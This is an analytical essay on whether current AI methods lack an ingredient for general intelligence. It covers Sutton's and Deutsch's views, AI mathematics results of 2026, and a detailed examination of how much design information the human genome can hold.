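Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* is a favourite text of people who want to scale language models, but Sutton thinks they are scaling the wrong thing. His reason, which he gave Patel in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), is that intelligence begins with a lifelong stream of sensations, actions and rewards. A squirrel tries something, sees what happens and adjusts. Its knowledge consists of expectations about that stream, which it can keep testing. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language "just a small veneer on the surface."

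A language model learns from records of what people said or did. Sutton objected that this gives it no goal in the outside world, and that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say. Patel answered that the model has a goal, predicting the next token, and that training corrects it when it is wrong. Sutton replied that predicting tokens changes nothing in the world. He added that the next token is the model's own action, whereas he was asking for a prediction of how the world will respond. Earlier, Patel had pointed to models that abandon a failing approach halfway through a mathematics problem and start again. That is a real adjustment, but it lasts only while the problem is in the model's working text, and the model's weights stay the same.

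Sutton thinks scale cannot make up for this mainly because of what he calls the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is too large and varied for anyone to teach a machine everything in advance. New employees become useful by learning what a particular client likes and how a particular company works. A larger training set will cover more companies, but it can't include what will happen at that company next month.

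The obvious remedy is to keep updating the weights after deployment, but training a network on something new can damage what it already knows, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton sees this as one case of a wider weakness in the usual method of adjusting weights, which finds a solution to the problems in the training data but does not favour solutions that will work elsewhere. When networks do generalise well, he thinks it is because researchers kept trying variations until they found one that did. Sutskever's complaint is similar. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a method of his own, so he may regard this part of the missing ingredient as nearly found. He also estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

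Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton conceded that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that in the history of AI, people who start with human knowledge get locked into it and lose to people who use more scalable methods. AlphaZero, for example, improved on AlphaGo by doing without human knowledge of the game. Sutton's argument rests on this track record, and he admitted that he was speculating about the reason for it.

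A language model that took a job, kept learning for months and became as good as an experienced colleague would refute Sutton's view that language models are the wrong place to start. Whether it also refuted his claim that an ingredient is missing would depend on how the model learned. If it simply kept good notes and its weights never changed, continual learning in Sutton's sense would be unnecessary. If developers had to invent a safe way to keep changing the weights, Sutton would have been right that something was missing, though Genewein and colleagues would call the invention an evolution of the current paradigm.

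### Deutsch on new explanations

Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford and a pioneer of quantum computing, is certain that AGI is possible because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object, including a brain. In his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in a shorter form, he argues that AI researchers are missing an account of how people create new explanations. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people guess at theories and then use criticism and experiment to get rid of the bad ones, rather than extracting theories from observations.

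Deutsch illustrates this with the calendar, in a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, an online discussion of the full essay. He had seen the year begin with "19" on thousands of days, but he was not surprised when it first began with "20". He would have been surprised if he had simply expected the future to be like the past. One participant answered that only a very naive statistical method, with very little data, would make this mistake. A learner that had seen other numbers pass from 99 to 100 could predict the change. The participant is right about calendars, but Deutsch meant the example to raise the harder problem of where an explanation comes from if nobody has thought of it before.

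The essay's other example is a program that explains dark matter. Its programmers can't specify the task by listing acceptable explanations, because they would first have to find those explanations themselves. Another reply in the discussion was that a program could generate hypotheses at random and test them against the data, which would work in principle but take far too long in practice. The same person added that creativity is "just search". Someone responded that dark matter is "just physics", which doesn't help physicists explain it.

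Deutsch (2019) similarly argues that Bayesian reasoning can raise or lower the probability of existing hypotheses as evidence comes in, but cannot supply a new one. The ideal agent AIXI avoids this problem only by considering every possible program from the start, which no computer can do.

Deutsch argued that more computation would not help because it would only speed up the wrong kind of program. He thought the obstacle was philosophical, because people would have to understand creativity before they could program it. He also thought a single idea might be enough, provided it was "one of the best ideas ever," because humans can create explanations and apes can't, even though their DNA differs very little. He wrote in 2012 that AGI research had made no progress in six decades. Developers have since built systems that can do a great deal of intellectual work, and they did it without the philosophical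 progress he considered a prerequisite.

Deutsch has agreed on what would change his mind. He discussed the matter on 24 September 2025 with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI (SlashGear, *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*). Altman asked about a future model that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory, and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had found the answer. Deutsch accepted that this would be convincing evidence (The Decoder, *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*). The choice of problem matters to him because he believes that human thinking is mostly about choosing what to care about.

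Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test that would not have to wait for new physics. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The cut-off would keep the answer out of the training data, so a success would be impressive, but a failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers normally use. The Free Press Journal, in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two or three years and was "updating nearer and nearer."

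### What the mathematics of 2026 refutes

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI that month, reported that he found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

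Claude can't have memorised this proof, because nobody had written one. Anyone who believes that language models only recombine what people have written must either give up that belief or define "recombine" so broadly that it also covers what mathematicians do.

Deutsch's test is stricter, and the proof does not pass it. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem, and people decided that Claude should work on it. Alpöge also guided the approach for much of the way, until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). And a proof can show that something is true without doing much to explain why. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners had drawn this distinction in September, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major problems but argued that the real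 goal was understanding. The first release of the proof ran to 17 million lines, but a version of 76,000 lines appeared five days later, so most of the original was not essential to the argument.

One famous proof might owe a lot to one talented guide, so a larger collection of results from OpenAI is better evidence of what a model can do with little help. On 6 October 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them with very little help. According to the Xena Project's November article on the manuscripts, about 45% came with proof code that a computer could check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts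 the day after posting them because of a sign error.

These results count against the stronger readings of Sutskever's claim. We would not expect someone who had only drilled contest problems to produce new mathematics on hundreds of different questions. The skill did transfer from practice to research, but it stayed within mathematics, where practice material is plentiful and a computer can often check the answer. Sutskever's complaint was about performance outside such fields.

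Sutton's and LeCun's arguments are less affected. In 2025, when Patel brought up the models' gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton had already distinguished mathematics from learning about the physical world. He said that working out the consequences of assumptions is like planning, whereas a machine has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. LeCun also readily grants that language models can write code and pass the bar exam.

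Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker gives models the goal and the ground truth that Sutton says language models lack, and its success supports his emphasis on trial and error. But these models began by imitating human text, which poses some difficulty for his view because it suggests that imitation can be a good place to start, at least where answers are easy to check.

### Consistency and sight

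Models that solve hard problems can still fail on easy ones. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had already got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Those five averaged 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

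A model that always failed the same 3% of questions would still score 97% for consistency. A score of 86% means that it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on roughly another tenth of the questions, which resembles the earlier example of the two alternating bugs. This pattern need not have a deep cause, because a model that makes random slips 3% of the time will answer correctly five times in a row 86% of the time. Further refinement could make such slips rarer without any new principle of learning. The exam also concentrates on known weak spots, so it probably overstates how often models fail ordinary questions.

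Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. This fits LeCun's claim, since he would expect systems built around language to be weakest at seeing. But the exam doesn't come close to testing that claim, because the best models got nearly all the questions right on one try, and recognising what is in a picture is much easier than predicting what will happen if a robot pushes something over.

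### Why the successes don't show that scaling was enough

Anthropic's Riemann proof does not settle the argument in favor of scaling, because developers had added reinforcement learning and long chains of thought since GPT-3. To show that scale alone was enough, someone would have to train a much larger model with the methods of 2020 and get comparable mathematics from it.

Sutskever said in 2025 that he wouldn't even call the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning "scaling". Amodei would, because he counts an objective that can keep driving improvement among the things to scale. Each can therefore regard the mathematics of 2026 as support for his own position.

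The claims become even harder to judge over time. An ingredient that was missing in 2025 may since have been discovered, which would make the original claim look wrong even though it was right at the time. Outsiders could not examine the model that produced OpenAI's manuscripts, so they could not tell whether it was a larger version of a familiar model or the product of a new idea.

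## The genome-size argument and its numbers

The genome-size argument starts from people, the clearest example of general intelligence, and from the fact that a baby gets only a limited amount of information from its parents' DNA. The argument has four steps:

1. Whatever design for intelligence a baby is born with comes from its genome.
2. The human genome holds little information, less than a gigabyte.
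3. The innate design for intelligence therefore has a short description.
4. People can therefore find that design, or write something equivalent.

The design here includes only what nobody has to learn. An adult also knows a language, a trade and many faces, none of which is in the DNA. Leaving aside what the egg cell and the womb contribute, the reasoning is sound up to the conclusion that the design has a short description. The weakest step is from a short description to a design that people can find, because a short description can still be very hard to find, as with a 32-character encryption key that nobody can guess.

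### From 775 megabytes to eight

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, labeled A, C, G and T. Each unit pairs with a fixed partner on a second strand, so a "base pair" is one choice out of four, or two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, which is about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes (MB).

Published figures differ only by rounding. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) puts the limit on the information in the genome at about a gigabyte, equivalent to an hour or so of streamed video. *Lost in translation* gives about 6 billion bits and compares this to an old compact disc. A person has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are so alike that listing their differences would add little information.

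A file compressor could shrink the total somewhat, because much of the sequence is repetitive. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) found that repeats make up 53 to 58% of apes' chromosomes, not counting the sex chromosomes. Many repeats are transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to new places. According to *Human and Chimpanzee* (The Panda's Thumb, 2025), transposable elements make up about 45% of the human genome, and well over 90% of them have no function.

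But the copies have mutated since, and a compressor that reproduces the sequence exactly must record every change. If half the genome consists of copies, each differing from its original at one letter in ten, recording the position and content of the changes would take about 0.63 bits per copied letter, compared with two bits for a letter outside the copies. The genome would then average 1.3 bits per letter and still take up about 510 MB. Getting a much smaller figure requires leaving out DNA that does nothing, which means first deciding which DNA that is.

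The usual test of whether a stretch of DNA matters is whether natural selection preserves it. Individuals with a damaged copy of DNA that matters tend to leave fewer descendants, so it changes more slowly than DNA that doesn't. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, applied this test to insertions and deletions, which are mutations that add or remove letters. They lined up the genomes of pairs of mammals and measured the distances between these mutations. In DNA that does nothing, the mutations fall more or less at random, which should make long undisturbed stretches rare. The real genomes had far more of these stretches than a formula for random mutations predicts, and the excess gives the amount of DNA that selection protects.

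Closely related species share more functional DNA than distant ones, because species gain and lose it as they evolve. Humans share an estimated 111 million letters of it with horses, but only 69 million with mice. Rands and colleagues extrapolated this trend to zero evolutionary distance and estimated that 253 million letters, or 8.2% of the human genome, are functional, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2%. At two bits per letter, that is about 63 MB. They assumed that each type of functional DNA is gained and lost at a constant rate, and they acknowledge that the result could be too high.

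Estimates of this fraction differ mainly because researchers count different things. The ENCODE consortium counted DNA that shows biochemical activity, and by that standard about 80% of the human genome is functional. But a cell can copy a stretch of DNA, or a protein can attach to it, without affecting the organism's survival. Rands and colleagues conclude that much of what ENCODE marked could disappear without harm.

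Studies based on selection had given estimates from 3 to 15% of the genome. The low estimates leave out DNA that matters in only some of the species compared, and some of the high ones came from badly aligned genomes. *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome*, a 2010 comparison of humans with 33 other mammals, used a different method and estimated about 7%. A comparison that broad tends to miss DNA that matters only in primates, and *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* (2023) has since found regulatory DNA of this kind. The dispute makes little difference to the genome-size argument, because even 80% of the genome would be only 620 MB.

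The part that encodes proteins is much smaller. The figures of Rands and colleagues imply about 33 million letters of protein-coding DNA under selection, roughly 1% of the genome, or 8 MB. That is too low for the design of a brain, because much of the other protected DNA helps control when and where cells use their genes, which a growing brain depends on.

These figures cover the whole body, including the liver and the immune system. Many genes serve several organs, so nobody can neatly separate out the brain's share. The 63 MB figure is probably too high for the brain alone, both because it includes other organs and because some letters in a protected stretch can change without harm.

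### Kurzweil's and Nielsen's estimates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a smaller number in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He wrote that a genome of 800 million bytes contains only 23 million bytes of useful information once the redundancies are removed, which is less than Microsoft Word contains. His example of a redundancy is Alu, a sequence repeated hundreds of thousands of times.

Ordinary compression is unlikely to get close to 23 MB, because the copies of Alu are no longer identical. The figure makes sense only if the differences between copies don't matter. In that case it is an estimate of how much DNA is useful, and it is a little over a third of Rands and colleagues' estimate. Kurzweil has elsewhere put the compressed genome at 50 to 100 million bytes, so the exact number doesn't seem important to him.

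Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, a scathing reply, reports that Kurzweil extended the calculation to about a million lines of code, and that the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed this might be enough to simulate the brain. At 25 bytes a line, a million lines would be 25 MB. But a program derived from the genome would at best describe how a brain grows, not how the finished brain works.

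Michael Nielsen's version of the argument is based only on the DNA that humans don't share with chimpanzees. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, he guesses that this DNA holds the most interesting principles of human thought. By his figures, the two genomes differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of this difference affects the brain, so he assumes half for the sake of argument. That leaves 125 million bits, or about 16 MB.

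English text carries about one bit of information per letter, so 125 million bits is equivalent to 25 million words, or about 30 copies of the King James Bible. Nielsen thinks this may be too much for one person to understand, but that a group of specialists could perhaps manage it. He doubts anyone will ever find a program of a thousand lines or fewer that produces intelligence.

Nielsen admits that chimpanzees are remarkable thinkers and that the key to intelligence may be mostly in the DNA that humans share with them. If so, the 16 MB describes only an improvement on chimpanzee intelligence, and the whole design could be closer to the 63 MB of DNA under selection.

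### Nielsen's estimate and the complete ape genomes

Newer data make the difference between humans and chimpanzees look much larger. Yoo and colleagues sequenced the genomes of chimpanzees and five other apes almost completely, including repetitive regions that earlier projects had left out. They found that 12.5 to 27.3% of an ape genome, depending on the species, has no simple one-to-one match in another. *Beyond the 99* puts the difference between humans and chimpanzees at about 15%. That would be 465 million letters, nearly four times Nielsen's count. If half of those letters concerned the brain, they would hold 465 million bits, or 58 MB, at two bits per letter.

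But this would overstate the information, because most of the 15% consists of blocks that one genome has and the other lacks. According to Yoo and colleagues, such gaps affect 5 to 15 times as much sequence as single-letter changes do, and many of the blocks are repeats. If one species has a thousand copies of a sequence and another has three hundred, the extra copies add a lot of DNA but very little information. The Panda's Thumb explains that geneticists usually count each gap as a single difference, however long it is, and leave out tandem repeats, where the same sequence occurs many times in a row. The same two genomes can therefore differ by 1% or 15%, depending on the counting method.

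*Beyond the 99* reports that chimpanzees also differ from one another by up to 9%. They all have chimpanzee minds, so most of that variation can't matter much to what makes chimpanzee intelligence different from ours. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes*, published in September 2026, aligns 20 human and ape genomes, which lets researchers separate the differences between species from ordinary variation among people.

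Nielsen's method also contains an error in the other direction, because two bits are enough to specify a letter but not its position in the genome. If one letter in a hundred differs, listing the positions and new letters takes nearly ten bits per difference. The 31 million scattered differences would then need about 300 million bits, more than Nielsen's total for all the differences combined.

A better estimate would count only the differences that could matter. If 8.2% of the 465 million letters were functional, as in the genome as a whole, that would be 38 million letters, or about 10 MB, and half of that would be 5 MB. The true share is probably lower, because selection removes many changes to functional DNA. Nielsen's 16 MB is therefore roughly the right order of magnitude, though more by luck than because the method was sound.

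### Brains, models and code

All these numbers are tiny compared with the size of a list of the brain's connections. Zador assumes 100 billion neurons with at least a thousand connections (synapses) each, or at least 100 trillion in total. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is a little more than 100 billion. A list of where every connection leads would therefore need at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 million MB, which is roughly 600,000 times the size of the genome.

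Other assumptions give different totals, but all are far larger than the genome. One bit per synapse, which *Lost in translation* considers implausibly low, would give 12.5 million MB. Nielsen allows ten numbers for each connection and gets about 70 quadrillion bits, or nearly 9 billion MB.

| Item | Basis | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal code for training a language model | A few thousand lines | Less than 1 MB |
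| Protein-coding DNA under selection | 33 million letters | 8 MB |
| Nielsen's figure for the brain | Half the human–chimpanzee difference | 16 MB |
| Kurzweil's figure for the genome | "Useful information" only | 23 MB |
| All human DNA under selection | 253 million letters | 63 MB |
| Whole human genome | 3.1 billion letters | 775 MB |
| Weights of a large language model | A trillion weights, two bytes each | 2 million MB |
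| List of the brain's connections | 100 trillion connections, 37 bits each | 460 million MB |

The weights of a large model take up about 2,600 times as much space as the whole genome, but the code that trains them is smaller than any of the genome estimates. If DNA is like source code, as Genewein and colleagues suggest, people have already written learning algorithms well within the size that the genome allows. That shows how little length has to do with the difficulty, since researchers needed decades to arrive at those few thousand lines. (Some forecasters use the genome differently, as a guide to how many weights an AI would need, in a method called the "genome anchor".)

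The comparison is loose because the training code relies on compilers, chips and trillions of words of human writing that are not in the file, and the genome relies on a living cell.

### Zador's genomic bottleneck

Zador calls the mismatch between the genome and the brain's wiring the "genomic bottleneck". It doesn't affect every animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one yes-or-no entry for every possible connection takes about 91,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, more than enough to list its wiring, and worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same connections.

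The human genome is only about 30 times as large as the worm's, but the human brain has hundreds of millions of times as many neurons. Zador concludes that our genome must contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size, although a brain wired this way would not do much. Real brains seem to use richer rules. Molecules on the surfaces of other cells help guide growing nerve fibres to their targets, and the cortex, the brain's outer layer, may consist largely of one small circuit repeated many times.

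Zador's main claim is that these rules encode much more than a method of learning. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind their biological parents dig. Zador therefore thinks that most animal behaviour comes from structure present at birth, and that this structure also lets animals learn so quickly.

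If instincts and ready-made circuits take up much of the 63 MB, the brain's learning algorithm must be even smaller. But the algorithm might achieve little without them, in which case an engineer who found it would have only part of the design.

Zador also suspects that the bottleneck is useful. A genome with no room for details has to hold rules that work in many situations, much as a small model can't memorise its training data. He points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours, so evolution could have given us a bigger one. This is weak evidence, though, because a longer genome doesn't necessarily hold more useful information, and most of ours appears to do nothing.

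### Growing a network from a smaller one

Zador and three colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), a small "genomic" network generates the weights of a larger one, which does the task. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole large network.

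Training alternates between the two networks. The researchers first train the large network briefly on the task, starting from random weights. They then train the small network to reproduce the large one's new weights as closely as it can. Finally, they replace the large network's weights with ones generated by the small network and start the next round. After 500 rounds, they measure the large network's innate ability, which is how well it performs with the generated weights before any further training.

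One task was to recognise handwritten digits, where guessing gets 10% right. The large network had 636,010 weights and got about 98% right with ordinary training. A small network with 1,973 weights, 322 times fewer, generated a large network that got 94% right without further training. A small network with only 613 weights generated one that got 79% right. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, so the small network had encoded how the weights were arranged and not just their typical sizes.

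Photographs were harder. For small colour pictures of things such as aeroplanes, cars and cats, the large network had about 1.4 million weights. A small network with 92 times fewer weights gave it an innate score of 76%, compared with 89% after full training. But in the video game BeamRider, performance stayed close to that of a fully trained network even when the small network had about 3,500 times fewer weights than the large one.

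The generated networks started with higher scores, but they did not learn any faster. In the photograph task, their learning curve matched that of a randomly initialized network once that network had reached the same score.

Shuvaev and colleagues hoped the bottleneck would keep the general features of a task and drop the details, so that the generated network would also help with new tasks. This worked only some of the time. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. But a network generated for photographs learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the training data instead of 20. This was as good as copying all the weights of a trained photograph network, although the small network had 92 times fewer weights to pass on.

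The benefit came from the early layers, which detect simple visual features. With only the first layer carried over, a generated network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Carrying over only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

Another experiment used a simulated cheetah that earned rewards for running fast. Networks trained in the ordinary way often made the cheetah move oddly, such as by sliding on its back, while the generated networks made it run normally. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the generated networks did badly at first but adapted much faster than direct copies of ordinary ones. The compression was only about fivefold, from a network of 6,092 weights.

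These results support the third step of the genome-size argument by showing that a short description can produce a network that works from the start. But the largest compression was about 3,500-fold, far less than the 600,000-fold gap between the human genome and a list of the brain's connections. Part of the compression may also reflect redundancy in the large networks, since engineers can often delete 90% of a network's weights with little loss in performance.

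Shuvaev and colleagues reply that their method should compress larger networks more. Doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label, so the smallest possible genomic network grows very slowly. This shows that a small network could address every neuron in a huge brain, but not that it could wire them usefully.

The experiments give less support to the claim that people can find the short description. In every round, the small network learned by copying weights the large network had just learned through ordinary training, so the researchers already had a method that could solve the task. They point out that evolution can't work this way, because what an animal learns during its life does not rewrite its genes. They also supplied the learning algorithm, and the small networks encoded only the starting weights.

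## Does a small genome mean that intelligence is simple?

Critics of the genome-size argument mostly accept that the human genome is a small file, but they deny that its size measures the complexity of a brain. A genome does nothing without a cell to read it and a body to grow in, and the resulting brain needs years of experience. Evolution also took hundreds of millions of years to produce the genome. Any of these might hold complexity that a count of DNA letters leaves out.

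### The cell that reads the genome

PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, wrote the reply to Kurzweil that Gizmodo published in 2010. Myers argued that the genome "is not the program; it's the data." In his view, the program is the growth of the organism, during which cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a brain protein made of 184 amino acids. A cell needs only 552 letters of DNA, or 138 bytes, to make it. But RHEB interacts with several other proteins to help control how fast cells multiply. Nobody could work this out from the 552 letters, so biologists had to discover it by experiment.

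In terms of description length, Myers was pointing to the translator between two languages, which could be very long when one of them is a living cell. To turn a description in DNA into ordinary code, an engineer might also need a program that does the cell's job:

length in computer code ≤ length in DNA + length of the translator

If the translator took up a million megabytes, we could not estimate the size of an AI program from the 63 MB of human DNA under selection.

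The translator, the machinery that copies genes and builds proteins, probably contributes little to the design of a brain. It is much older than brains, and yeast, which has no neurons, uses much the same machinery. It would be a remarkable coincidence if this machinery contained a plan for intelligence. An egg cell with random DNA would build useless proteins. Humans and chimpanzees share nearly all of this machinery, so it can't explain why their minds differ.

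A fertilised egg contains more than DNA. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) points to its starting set of proteins and to the packaging of its DNA, which leaves some stretches accessible and closes off others. But the genomes of the previous generation directed both of these, so counting them separately would mostly count the same information twice. As the embryo grows, it makes new proteins, some of which switch genes on or off, so each new type of cell uses the genome differently. The rest of development follows from physics and chemistry, which the genome does not have to encode.

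Only one part of Myers's objection still holds, that a computer can't rely on chemistry the way a cell does. A protein folds without instructions, but in 2010 nobody could reliably calculate its shape from its sequence. (AI has since solved that problem, as Worden (2022) notes in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*.) But the genome-size argument doesn't require simulating proteins, and artificial neural networks already learn without them. Kurzweil made a similar defence, which Myers (2010) quotes in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. He said he had never proposed to reconstruct the brain from the genome, and had mentioned the genome's size only as evidence that the brain's design is less complex than some people think.

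Kurzweil was right on that narrower point. A program for the same design might be several times longer or shorter than the genome, but there is no obvious reason it would be a million times longer.

### How growth adds detail

In his second post, Myers argued that growth adds information. If a process starts from a small seed and later interactions keep adding information, the size of the seed doesn't limit how complex the result can be. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in a processor and concludes that the operating systems and games that run on it must be simple.

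The comparison doesn't suit an embryo very well, because programmers add information to a game from outside. Growth can make a brain look far more intricate than its genome. But a genome of n bits has only 2ⁿ possible versions, so if growth follows the same rules every time, it can produce at most 2ⁿ different brains.

The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger makes a more careful case in his book *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021). He argues that a brain's wiring comes from a long series of steps, each of which sets the conditions for the next, and that there is in general no way to get the final wiring without going through the steps. His model is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white squares that a simple rule updates repeatedly. Each square's new colour depends on its old colour and those of its two neighbours. Three squares can be coloured in eight ways, so eight bits are enough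 to specify a rule. One of these rules, Rule 110, can in principle carry out any computation if given the right starting row.

Hiesinger is right that growth can take a great deal of work that nobody knows how to skip. But a program of a few hundred bytes can reproduce the whole pattern that Rule 110 makes when it starts from a single black square and runs for a million rows. Running the rule takes computation but no further design. Similarly, AI developers can't work out a model's weights without training it, but a computer does the training for them. The need for growth would be a serious obstacle only if it took more computation than engineers could get.

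Real growth also involves chance. Mitchell and Cheney note that genetically identical animals differ even when raised in nearly identical conditions, just as the same recipe never gives exactly the same cake. Kurzweil claimed that the brain is highly repetitive. He wrote that the cerebellum, which helps with skilled movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Myers thinks chance variation undermines this claim. He answered that each of the cortex's pyramidal neurons is "as unique as a snowflake", that the differences matter, and that the genome does not specify them.

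Chance does add information, since a complete record of one person's brain would have to include every accident of its growth. But natural selection can only preserve a design that works in each new generation, with a new set of accidents. Where variety is useful, the genome may need only a very short instruction to produce it. AI developers do something similar when they fill a new neural network with random weights, and training from different random weights usually gives a model about as good.

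Mitchell and Cheney's own proposal implies that the brain's design could be short and still almost impossible for a person to read. They compare the genome to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress pictures into a few numbers and rebuild the pictures from them. In this comparison, evolution compressed the design into the genome, and each embryo rebuilds it as it develops. After training on pictures of horses, some autoencoders can produce new horses from new sets of numbers, although no single number need stand for the legs or the mane. Most genetic variants likewise have tiny effects on many traits, and most traits depend on many variants.

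### Experience and culture

Myers's comparison with a processor works much better for what people learn after birth. He points out that a perfect emulator of an Intel chip does not come with a copy of *Halo: Reach*, and a newborn's brain likewise does not come with algebra or Swahili.

Experience could soon give a person more information than the genome does. Suppose a person learns just one useful bit per second, for 16 waking hours a day. After 20 years, they will have learned about 420 million bits, or 53 MB, which is close to the 63 MB of DNA under selection. Nobody knows the true rate, but the claim that an adult's intelligence fits into the genome omits the large part that comes from experience.

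The objection about learned knowledge doesn't refute the genome-size argument, which already sets such knowledge aside, but it does make the conclusion more modest. A short innate design may be enough for a system that can become intelligent in a suitable environment, but an engineer who copied the design would still have to supply the environment. Developers already supply part of it by training models on a large share of what people have written.

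A more ambitious version of the objection draws on Developmental Systems Theory, a school of thought that Mitchell and Cheney describe. It treats the genome as one of many inherited resources, alongside the cell, the environment and, in some species, culture. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without writing, algebra or controlled experiments. If those inventions account for much of what we call general intelligence, a copy of the innate design alone would be less capable than a modern scientist.

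This would make the genome a poor guide to how much information a superintelligence needs in total. If anything, the innate part would be smaller, because the more culture contributes, the less the genome has to. Still, reading a culture's records may not replace growing up in it, as Sutton's argument about learning from experience suggests.

### Short programs that take a long time to run

An object with a short description can still take an enormous amount of computation to produce. In the 1980s the physicist and computer scientist Charles Bennett introduced a measure of this called logical depth. An object's depth is the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest program, or from one slightly longer. The definition allows slightly longer programs because a few extra bits can sometimes save a great deal of time.

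A million coin tosses have a very long description but almost no depth, because the program just prints them. A million characters of repeated "AB" have a short description and almost no depth. A table of the planets' positions for every day of the next century is deeper, because a short program can produce it from the laws of motion and today's positions, but needs a lot of calculation to do so. A list of the best move in every possible chess position would be far deeper, unless there is an undiscovered shortcut. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a short program could in principle produce the list by playing out every line to the end, but no computer could ever finish running it.

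So a 63 MB design might be simple in the sense of being short and still be very deep. We know the design runs at a practical speed, at least on biological hardware, because a human brain grows in nine months and learns a profession in a few decades. But that doesn't show how long it takes to find the design. Evolution's long search doesn't show whether the design is deep or shallow, because a slow search can end at something that a better method would have found quickly.

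Bennett also proved his "slow growth law", which says that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. AI researchers might still find a deep design quickly, because they don't start from shallow materials. They have their own evolved brains and trillions of words written by other people, and that writing may contain some of the results of evolution's long computation.

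Of all these objections, the gap between a short design and one that people can find does the most damage.

### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

In 2006, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a theorem that seems to show that intelligence cannot be simple. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. A predictor "learns" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. The theorem says that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a description length of up to n bits must itself have a description length of at least about n bits.

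To prove this, we can take any predictor and write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each digit it predicts. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong. The program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so the sequence's shortest description is at most slightly longer than the predictor's. Every simple predictor therefore fails on at least one simple sequence. If a predictor can learn every sequence with a description of up to n bits, the sequence it fails on must have a longer description, so the predictor must be at least about n bits long.

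Legg also shows that the limit is nearly exact. A predictor for all sequences of up to a million bits needs no more than about 1,000,041 bits, plus a fixed amount of code.

The theorem implies that a brain with an innate design of 63 MB, or about 500 million bits, will fail to learn some patterns whose descriptions are much longer than that. This limit matters little, because nobody has ever needed to learn every pattern of that complexity. A simple predictor can still learn particular sequences that are far more complex than itself. For example, a predictor that always guesses zero will eventually get every digit right in any sequence that ends in an endless run of zeros, even if the sequence begins with a billion random digits.

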